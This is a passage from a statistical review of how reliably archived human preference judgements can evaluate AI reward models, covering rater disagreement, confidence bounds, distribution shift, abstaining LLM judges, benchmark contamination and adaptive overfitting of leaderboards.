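| They expected different results, for example from a technique | 23% |
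| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

The calculation assumes that judges disagree because of slips, which is true of the misreadings but not of the two largest categories. A researcher who cares more about novelty than tractability will probably still do so next week, and would give the same verdict again. When judges expect different results, there may be a right answer, but someone would have to run the experiment to find it.

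### What anonymous votes cannot show

TASTE could separate slips from lasting disagreement because the researchers were there to explain their judgements, but most archives contain only votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two options cannot separate slips from lasting disagreement, however many votes there are.

Saravanan and colleagues describe people's views of a pair with three quantities. The average preference, μ, runs from −1 (everyone prefers *b*) to 1 (everyone prefers *a*). The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people's individual average preferences. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if two equal camps always vote in opposite ways. The third quantity, α, is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. They assume that people forced to choose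 in such cases pick *a* or *b* with equal probability.

The share of votes for *a* is (1+μ)/2, so anonymous votes reveal μ. They reveal nothing else about the pair, because any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

would produce the same votes. If the votes split evenly, everyone may be choosing at random between outputs they find hard to compare, there may be two camps with firm and opposite views, or nobody may have a preference at all. A team might respond to the first case by averaging votes, to the second by training separate reward models for the two camps, and to the third by leaving the pair out. A million more anonymous votes would not show which response is right.

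Asking the same people again does help. Let *D*<sub>diff</sub> be the chance that two different people disagree on the pair, and *D*<sub>same</sub> the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

When 84% of the votes on a pair go to one output, two different people disagree 27% of the time. If the minority votes are random slips, a person asked twice will also give different answers 27% of the time, so τ is 0. If the minority votes come from people who consistently prefer the other output, nobody changes their answer, and τ is 0.54. Repeated questions can't be used to estimate α, which requires letting people abstain.

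Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and repeated judgements from real people are harder to interpret. Someone who remembers their first answer may give it again even if it was a slip, which would look like lasting disagreement. Lasting disagreement also may not be about values, since a person can believe something false for years.

An archive with one vote per pair gives even less information, because it doesn't show how often the judges agree with one another. If a reward model agrees with 70% of the votes, the model may be right on 70% of the pairs and all the votes correct, or the model may be right on every pair and 30% of the votes wrong. The formula for *s* gives 70% in both cases.

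While the original voters are still available, a team can show them a few hundred of the old pairs again, and show the same pairs to others from the same group, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from differing tastes and how much from individual voters being inconsistent. Afterwards it can only hire new people, whose votes would show how often they disagree with the original voters, but not whether an original voter would have changed their mind on a second look. Records of who cast each vote can help a little, because a person's taste may show up across many pairs, but PPE's voters each cast too few votes for this to work.

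### More pairs or more votes per pair?

A team that can still collect votes has to choose between covering more items and getting more votes on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice for a fixed total of *N* items times *K* raters per item.

They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels and used it to simulate answers from a human panel and two AI models. They drew model A's answers from the same distribution as the panel's and model B's from that distribution mixed with noise, so A was better by construction. They then asked how many human judgements a test would need to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

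The answer depended on the measure. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer to an item matches the panel's. Total variation compares the full distribution of answers, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split. The table gives the smallest budget that worked when B's distribution was 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Labels | Accuracy: judgements | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgements | Total variation: raters per item |
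|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. In a simulation with 2,500 judgements of toxic comments, A scored higher than B 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 23% of the time with 250 raters on each of ten items. Ten items are very few, and majority voting also hides B's noise because B's most common answer is often still right.

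Korn and Welty (2026), summarising the study in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice suits measures like total variation. Pairwise accuracy against a stored verdict is closer to the accuracy columns, so a team that only wants to know which of two reward models is more accurate should probably collect more pairs rather than more raters. Even for total variation, the confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight raters.

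These numbers may not carry over exactly to reward models. The simulated models gave as many answers to each item as the panel did, whereas a reward model gives one fixed verdict for each pair. Pandita and colleagues also did not check their results by collecting new labels.

Their simulated raters had no habits that carried over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added such habits and found that the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot safety labels and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

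A judge's habits matter most when that person supplies many of the labels, as in TASTE, because more labels from the same person will reflect the same tastes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar effect for LLM judges. On three of four benchmarks, two judges on 30 items gave more reliable results than one judge could on any number of items.

### Leaving out the contested pairs

Most benchmark makers remove the pairs that judges disagree on. In TASTE, requiring strong confidence and a two-point gap left fewer than 2% of the comparisons that the researchers' revised scores allowed. Baig and colleagues applied these filters to the judgements of the person who set the label, so the other researchers' scores could still serve as a check. However, they tested the filters on the same set of scores, so the 77% figure may be somewhat too high.

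Other filters keep only the pairs on which all raters agree. This makes the agreement rate 100% by construction, so it no longer measures label quality. Suppose two people vote on each pair, agree on 73% of pairs, and a team keeps only those. If all disagreement comes from random slips, the share of wrong labels falls from 16% to 3.5%, and a perfect reward model would score about 96%. But if people are evenly divided on 54% of the original pairs and agree on the rest, the two raters will still agree by chance on half of the divided pairs. Those chance agreements make up 37% of the filtered set, and the best possible score is about 82%.

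Filtering is reasonable if the aim is to find a reward model's clear mistakes. If nearly everyone prefers one output and the reward model prefers the other, the reward model is probably wrong, whereas there is little point in penalising it on pairs that split the judges about evenly. With cleaner labels, a team also needs fewer pairs to tell two reward models apart.

But pairs of new outputs will include contested ones, which a filtered benchmark leaves out. A reward model that is right on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of contested ones would score 90% on the filtered benchmark. If 40% of next month's pairs are contested, it would be right on 78% overall.

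That example assumes that the contested pairs have right answers, and some do. In the TASTE discussions, researchers sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread the proposal. A careful reader might have seen a serious flaw that the other missed. Filtering by agreement removes such pairs along with those that are matters of taste, even though a reward model that makes the same mistake could do real damage.

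With several votes per pair, a team can keep the contested pairs and report them separately. It can also compare the reward model's predicted probabilities with the votes. If people split 60–40, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a score gap of about 0.4. A reward model with a gap of 3 on that pair predicts a 95–5 split, which is far too confident, but pairwise accuracy would not detect the error.

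## What does a score on a fixed test set prove statistically?

Even if every stored verdict were correct, a test set would contain only a few of the outputs that a reward model will score. Statistics can show how much accuracy on those few may differ from accuracy on the rest, but only if the two groups are alike. In the simplest case, they are exchangeable.

### When test items and future items are alike

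If a reward model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole population is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 84% on 1,865 items, the size of RewardBench 2, has a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points either way. The best model's score of 66% on the 160 precise instruction-following items has a margin of about 7 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many items.

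The best model's overall score of 84.1 has a somewhat wider margin of error, about 2.1 points if we treat the Ties score as a plain accuracy. The margin is wider because Malik and colleagues average six domain scores with equal weight, and the small domains add most of the uncertainty. Equal weighting also means the score represents an odd population of prompts, in which a sixth are questions with several right answers. If every item counted equally, the same model would score about 89%.

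To compare two reward models on the same items, we need to know how often only one of them was right. On precise instruction following, the best model got 106 items right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99, but the published averages don't show on how many items only one was right. Suppose there were 31 such items, and the best model was right on 19 and Gemini on 12. Two equally good models would split 31 items at least that unevenly about 28% of the time. If there were only seven such items and the best model was right on all of them, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

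The formula also assumes that items are independent. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each prompt, and a reward model that overlooks the error in one of them will often overlook it in the others. If the results of any two comparisons from one prompt have correlation ρ, then *m* comparisons carry as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine comparisons are worth 1.8. Anyone who counted them as nine would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

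Strictly, the confidence interval describes agreement with the benchmark makers' labels, including the wrong ones, on other items they could have produced in the same way. It doesn't extend to future outputs, because the benchmark items weren't drawn at random from them.

### Rare and costly errors

Suppose that a reward model decides which answers a medical chatbot may send without review, and that a wrong approval could kill someone. A team compares *n* approvals with stored expert verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1−*q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

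$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reward model makes no errors in 1,000 approvals, that shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 0.3%. A perfect score on all of RewardBench 2 would lower that bound to about one in 620. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million verdicts with no errors, or 4.7 million with one error. At one minute per verdict, three million would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

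Engineers met this problem long before there were reward models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss civil aircraft systems that must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They ask what we should believe about a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. They assume that failures happen at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no idea of the rate. The probability that the program survives another *t* hours is then

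$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For the same chance of lasting a billion more hours, the test would have to run for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. If we count verdicts instead of hours, a reward model that has given 1,000 verdicts, all correct, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the next million all correct.

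An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but it rests mostly on that earlier trust. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

A good track record adds less assurance than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* past uses and we know nothing else about it, its expected chance of success next time is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). If one training recipe has produced ten sound reward models, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of being unsound, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

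Faster computers have since made very long software tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, which decides if each result is right, can be trusted. For a reward model, the oracle is the archive of human judgements. If one stored verdict in a thousand is wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to make about 3,000 errors in three million verdicts. Someone would have to rejudge those 3,000 cases to find out whether any of the errors were real.

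A team can get by with fewer verdicts if it concentrates them on the kinds of questions where dangerous errors are likely. Suppose that all dangerous errors occur on questions about drug doses, which make up 1% of use. About 300 clean verdicts on dose questions show that the error rate there is below 1%, so dangerous errors affect less than one output in 10,000 overall. With randomly chosen outputs, the same bound would take 30,000 verdicts. This method fails if dangerous errors also occur on other questions.

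Another option is to require less reliability from the component. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate also had to have separate safety mechanisms. By the same logic, a developer who cannot show that a reward model is safe enough to approve medical answers on its own can add an independent check, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

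### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 judged pairs, 20 of them about legal questions, and legal questions are about to make up half of all use. Importance weighting adjusts the archive to the new mix by giving each item a weight *w*, which is its category's share of future use divided by that category's share of the archive. Each legal pair then gets a weight of 25 (0.50/0.02), and each non-legal pair a weight of about 0.51 (0.50/0.98).

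If the reward model is right on 60% of the legal pairs and 90% of the others, its plain accuracy on the archive is 89.4%, and its weighted accuracy is 75%. The weighted figure is a better forecast but a much less precise one, since half of it depends on 20 pairs. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{20 \times 25^2 + 980 \times 0.51^2} \approx 78$$

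The archive's effective sample size is thus about 78, meaning it is about as informative as 78 pairs drawn at random from future use. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 2 for the plain accuracy. Adding more non-legal pairs could never raise the effective sample size above 80, but 20 more legal pairs would nearly double it.

A team can use importance weighting without live evaluators, because it can estimate the new mix from unlabelled outputs, for example by training a classifier to tell new outputs from archived ones. But the team has to assume that the reward model is as accurate on new legal pairs as on the archived ones. If the 20 archived legal pairs are all about tenancy and the new users ask about criminal charges, weighting counts each tenancy pair 25 times but still doesn't measure accuracy on criminal charges.

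### Cases that the archive does not contain

If the archive has no legal pairs at all, there is nothing to weight. Let *u* be the share of future use that resembles nothing in the archive, *e* the error rate on familiar cases and *x* the unknown error rate on unfamiliar ones. The total error rate is

$$E = (1-u)\,e + u\,x$$

The archive doesn't constrain the error rate on unfamiliar cases, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the error rate on familiar cases is 5% and 20% of use is unfamiliar, total error could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. More verdicts on familiar cases would give a better estimate of the error rate on those cases, but the range would stay 20 percentage points wide. To guarantee a total error of at most 10%, the team would have to show that no more than about 5% of use is unfamiliar.

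When an assumption might fail in use, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative estimate in which the system fails whenever the assumption does, which here gives a failure rate of 24%. This is probably too pessimistic for most reward models, since one that guessed on unfamiliar pairs would have a total failure rate of 14%. But a reward model can do worse than guessing, as Skywork-Reward did on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

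Even a large collection of unlabelled new outputs can't narrow the range without further assumptions. Two possible worlds could have the same archive, new outputs and reward model, but people would agree with all of the model's verdicts on the unfamiliar pairs in one world and disagree with all of them in the other. A method that uses only the archive and the unlabelled outputs must give the same estimate in both worlds, because its input is the same, although the true error rates are 4% and 24%. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 10 points in at least one of the worlds.

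This argument holds however many unlabelled outputs there are. It also holds if the team adds an LLM judge, because the judge's verdicts would be the same in both worlds. To narrow the range, the team has to make an assumption about the unfamiliar cases, such as that a given score gap means the same chance of being right on every topic. That assumption may be reasonable, but testing it on unfamiliar cases requires someone who can label some of them.

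### Judges that may abstain

To decide how confident a judge must be before it may rule, Jung and colleagues compute an upper bound on its error rate above each threshold. If *n* of the human-labelled calibration pairs exceed the threshold and the judge is wrong on *k* of them, the bound is the largest *R* for which

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,R) \le k\big) \ge \delta$$

where 1−δ is the confidence level. With no errors and δ = 0.05, this is the 3/*n* rule again. A claim of at most 10% error with 90% confidence needs at least 22 accepted pairs without a mistake, and a one-in-a-million claim still needs millions.

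The same method could work for a reward model, using the score gap as the measure of confidence. If that measure is poor, the guarantee still holds as long as errors generally become more common as confidence falls, but the judge abstains more often.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a looser rule. Their judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and they average the two probabilities. An average near 50% means low confidence. They then choose the most permissive threshold at which the accepted calibration pairs satisfy

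$$k + 1 \le \alpha n$$

where α is the target error rate. At a 10% target, ten accepted pairs are enough if none is wrong, and twenty are enough with one error. The rule demands less evidence because it promises less. It controls the error rate on average over all the calibration sets that a team might have drawn, whereas the rule of Jung and colleagues is meant to hold for at least a share 1−δ of those sets.

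Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits with a 10% target. The table gives results for their smallest and largest judges. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the judge ruled.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: error without abstaining | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage | Llama-3.1-70B: error without abstaining | Llama-3.1-70B: coverage |
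|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

Error on the accepted pairs averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. That meets the 10% target on average, but the error rate presumably exceeded it in many individual splits. The larger judge judged almost all of the RewardBench pairs but only 58% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, which are labelled by visitors' votes. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, coverage fell to 1.8% for the smaller judge and 7.2% for the larger.

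Some of this abstention is unavoidable. The best possible abstention rule would withhold only wrong verdicts. If a judge is wrong on a share μ of all pairs, even this rule must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its verdicts to bring the error rate down to α, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out. For the larger judge on MT-Bench, with a 10% target, the minimum is 16%. The judge in fact abstained on 46%, mainly because its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones well enough. A team can compute the minimum from an archive in advance and see whether selective judging is worth trying.

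Judges tend to abstain on the pairs that people find hard. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of the annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs and 82% on abstained ones. This supports the confidence measure, but it also means that the guarantee mostly covers the easier cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports fewer undecided cases after sending uncertain ones through a second evaluation mode, but leaves subjective judgements to future work. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) leaves open how people should review the remaining cases.

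Abstention can also distort comparisons between policies. If a judge tends to abstain on one policy's worst outputs, that policy will look better than it is.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable. The evidence is mixed on what happens when they aren't. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on outputs from one group of chatbots, tested them on outputs from another, and still met their target more than 90% of the time. But both groups came from the same collection, so users had probably asked them similar questions.

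Kotte tried a harsher change, setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, so a threshold with a valid guarantee on one dataset can fail on another. The 14 failures don't show how often a pairwise judge would fail, because these tasks differ from comparing two outputs and the models' overall error rate in these transfers was already above the target.

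An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold whenever it receives the true result of a case, missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers too. It worked much better when the data changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4%. Kotte also tested a monitor that received the true result of every case, and it correctly certified none of the 16. For pairwise judging, both methods would need live evaluators to keep labelling new pairs.

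*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) mentions variants that use importance weights, and others that give a separate guarantee for each group of cases. Separate guarantees would help with serious errors, because good results on harmless cases could not hide bad ones on dangerous cases. But each group needs its own labels. To claim at most 1% error on the dangerous group with 90% confidence, a team needs about 230 accepted pairs from that group with no errors. Li and colleagues, who extended such guarantees to larger sets of candidates, warn against reading them as certificates of absolute correctness.

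### Correcting a judge with a few new labels

If live evaluators can label a few hundred new pairs, an LLM judge can label many more, and the human labels can correct the judge's bias. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Suppose that we want to know a reward model's accuracy on new pairs. Let *s* be 1 if the reward model picks the output that a person prefers and 0 otherwise, and let *s̃* be the same with the judge in place of the person. The judge marks *N* pairs, and both the judge and a person mark another *n*. The estimate is

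$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

The first term is the reward model's accuracy according to the judge, and the second corrects it. Suppose the reward model agrees with the judge on 90% of 100,000 new pairs. On 400 other pairs, it agrees with the judge 91% of the time but with people only 85%. The judge therefore overstates the reward model's accuracy by about 6 points, perhaps because the two models make some of the same mistakes. The corrected estimate is 84%.

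The correction matters because even an accurate judge can mislead badly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that is right on a share *r* of pairs can overrate or underrate a model by up to 1−*r*. They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the ranking. Suppose several reward models are right on every pair that the judge gets right, and on some that it gets wrong. If the judge's verdicts serve as labels, each of those additional correct answers counts as an error, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

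Prediction-powered inference removes this bias, but it saves fewer human labels than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scores like these, no unbiased method can make *n* randomly chosen human labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where ρ is the correlation between *s* and *s̃*. In the example, suppose that the judge agrees with people on 89% of the 400 pairs. The correlation is then about 0.5, so the 400 human labels are worth about 536. That narrows the margin from 3.5 points to 3.0, if we use a refined version of the estimate that gives the judge less weight. Another million verdicts from the judge would make almost no difference.

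If the judge is no more accurate than the reward model, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. Intuitively, an accurate reward model makes few errors and a less accurate judge makes more, so when the two disagree, the judge is often the one that is wrong. Only a person can determine which of them made the mistake.

The savings were often smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With judges that gave right-or-wrong marks, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models from 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies they review, prediction-powered inference rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

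A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model under test can save more, because the limit rises from 2 to 20. A judge can be that much better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, but a reward model's task is also to check answers. If an LLM judge made a tenth of the reward model's mistakes, a team that could afford to run it would probably use it instead. The limit also applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

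The human labels have to come from a random sample of the new pairs. If nobody can supply them, a team can take the correction from the archive instead, on the assumption that the judge errs in the same way on old and new outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) works with the judge's error rates directly, and allows them to differ between kinds of output. In the simplest form of this idea, suppose the archive shows that a judge approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 76% of the new outputs, the share of good ones among them is

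$$\frac{0.76-0.20}{0.90-0.20} = 80\%$$

If the judge in fact approves 40% of the new bad outputs, because their faults are harder to spot, the same 76% approval rate means only 72% of the new outputs are good. The archive and the approval rate would look the same in both cases.

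## How does repeated use weaken a fixed test set?

A confidence interval for a test score is valid only if nobody used the test items to build or choose the reward model. This is rarely true of public benchmarks. Copies of the items turn up in training data, and developers keep whichever version of a model scores best. Eventually the leading scores get so close to the maximum that they hardly differ.

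Unlike a team with live evaluators, a team with only archived judgements can't replace a test set that repeated use has weakened, so it needs to know how fast its test set is weakening.

### Test items in the training data

The best-documented case concerns RewardBench. In autumn 2024, the top model on its leaderboard was a reward model that the company Skywork AI had trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert searched those pairs for prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. He found matches for 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 items, 530 of them in maths and code.

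Most of the matches came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let it write the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that the model reproduced them. If so, the test items reached the reward model's training data without anyone copying the benchmark on purpose.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that they removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, about 5,000, and released a cleaned dataset. Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original version. The cleaned data still had matches for 460 RewardBench prompts. Two other popular training sets also had matches, Preference 700K for 800 prompts and Nectar for 381.

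After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller Skywork model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench.

Lambert's script compared only prompts. A reward model trained on a test prompt with two other answers has not learned which of the benchmark's answers is right. There is no sign that the overlap inflated the scores.

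A later case is harder to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reported record scores on seven benchmarks using 26 million training pairs. An experimental version, 40M, added pairs whose labels the group had reversed. To prevent contamination, the group removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five words and found no real contamination.

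In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) points out that word matching misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Skywork had not released the training data, so he looked for a test that did not need it. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. The original answer letter was still there, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

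The 40M model dropped from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models of the same size dropped by 4.6 to 5.9 points. On 154 questions, that is a net loss of 21 correct verdicts for the 40M model and seven to nine for each of the others. The difference is probably too large to be chance, though Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction. It suggests that the 40M model relied on the template more than the others did, which could come from training on JudgeBench items or on other questions in a similar format. Wang says that his test is not definitive.

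He also worries that a leaderboard that flags known contamination penalises developers who publish their data, while those who keep it secret are harder to catch. Lambert could find the RewardBench overlap because both datasets were public.

### Keeping what scores well

A test set can lose value even if no test item enters the training data. Suppose a team trains 100 reward models, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them on the same 1,865 pairs. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 72.7% by luck alone. On 160 pairs, the size of RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following domain, the best would score about 79%. Real variants of one model share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

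Liu, Zeng and colleagues had this problem with their first models. They filtered their training data down to 66,000 pairs, and the larger model scored 96.3 on RewardBench. Adding 20,000 more selected pairs raised the score to 96.8. They did not release these models at the time, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains were real or a result of overfitting to the benchmark.

Selection also happens across the field, because developers copy whatever tops the leaderboard. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

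Malik and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they compared models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The scores were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They interpreted this as possible "metric capture" of RewardBench. If only some developers had tuned their models to it, the models' RewardBench scores would be inflated by different amounts, which would weaken the correlation.

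The evidence is weak, however. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published results for 24 older reward models from many developers, and the correlation calculated from those results is still high, at 0.87. These models also differ more in their data and design than one team's models do, which could lower the correlation even without tuning.

### When scores reach the ceiling

The 40M model scored 97.8 on RewardBench, so it got about 66 items wrong if every item counts equally. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a model could score above 97% only by matching some of the wrong labels.

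High scores had stopped being very informative even before that. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench but agreed with only 52.3% of the human votes in PPE, barely better than guessing. GRM-llama3-8B-distill agreed with 63.2% of the votes despite a lower RewardBench score of 86.2.

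A harder benchmark leaves room for scores to rise, but perhaps not for long. RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, and a month later the 40M model scored 86.5 on it. QRM-Gemma also did well, with 76.7, so a harder test by the same team did not reveal QRM-Gemma's weakness on human votes.

### How large the error can get

Suppose that a team fixes *k* reward models in advance and tests all of them on *n* independent items. With probability at least 1−δ, every score is within

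$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of that model's true accuracy. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that one average is far from its true value, and from adding up that chance over the *k* models. It covers the worst case, so it gives wider margins than the usual confidence interval. With 1,865 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.1 points for one model and 4.7 for 100. Testing many models is cheap because *k* appears only inside a logarithm.

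The formula fails if earlier scores influence later models. Suppose that someone submits 100 "reward models" that choose at random. About half of them will score slightly above 50%. The person reverses the verdicts of the others, so that all 100 now look slightly better than chance, and then submits a final model that takes a majority vote among them. Its expected score on the test set is roughly

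$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 models and 1,865 pairs, this is 57%, although the final model still guesses on any new pair. With 1,000 random models, it is 72%.

This trick needs only one fact about each submission, namely whether it scored above 50%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to bound the damage from such answers. After *k* yes-or-no answers, a team can have received at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences of results. If each sequence leads to one particular next model, the team is in effect choosing among 2<sup>*k*</sup> models fixed in advance. Putting 2<sup>*k*</sup> in place of *k* in the first formula gives

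$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)+k\ln 2}{2n}}$$

which grows roughly as the square root of *k*/*n*. The table applies the three formulas to 1,865 pairs.

| *k* | Margin for *k* models fixed in advance | Score inflation from the random-model trick | Margin for a model chosen after *k* yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 points | 2.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 7.3 points | 14.0 points |
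| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 22 points | 43 points |

Honest developers wouldn't submit random models, but a team does something similar by accident when it tries many small changes and combines the ones that raise its score.

### Revealing less about the test set

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, a way of answering questions about a test set while revealing little about it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each submitted model's score on the training set with its score on the hidden test set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise the developer sees the hidden-set score with some noise added. The algorithm stops answering after it has released a fixed number of hidden-set scores.

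The noise limits any single hidden item's effect on the answers. The number of models the algorithm can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them overfit.

The published theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden items to keep answers for 100 models within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, with a budget of only one overfitted model. Using a fresh set of 1,500 items for each model would give a similar guarantee with 150,000 items in total. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter calculations are possible, and they demonstrate the method on synthetic data, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a benchmark with 2,000 items.

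Developers usually train reward models on different kinds of pairs from those in the benchmark, so training and test scores would differ even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out. A benchmark's makers could avoid this by publishing a random half of the items and using the score on that half in place of the training score.

The Ladder mechanism, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. For most small changes, the developer therefore learns only that they did not help enough. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so the mechanism is better suited to running a leaderboard than to certifying each submission.

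### Evidence from image classification

There is some evidence from image classification that the worst case is rare. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, models that did better on the old tests generally also did better on the new ones, often by a larger margin. If developers had mainly been fitting the old test items, the newest models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

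This is encouraging for using a benchmark to rank reward models, but less so for certifying a model, because absolute scores were up to 15 points lower on new items made in nearly the same way.

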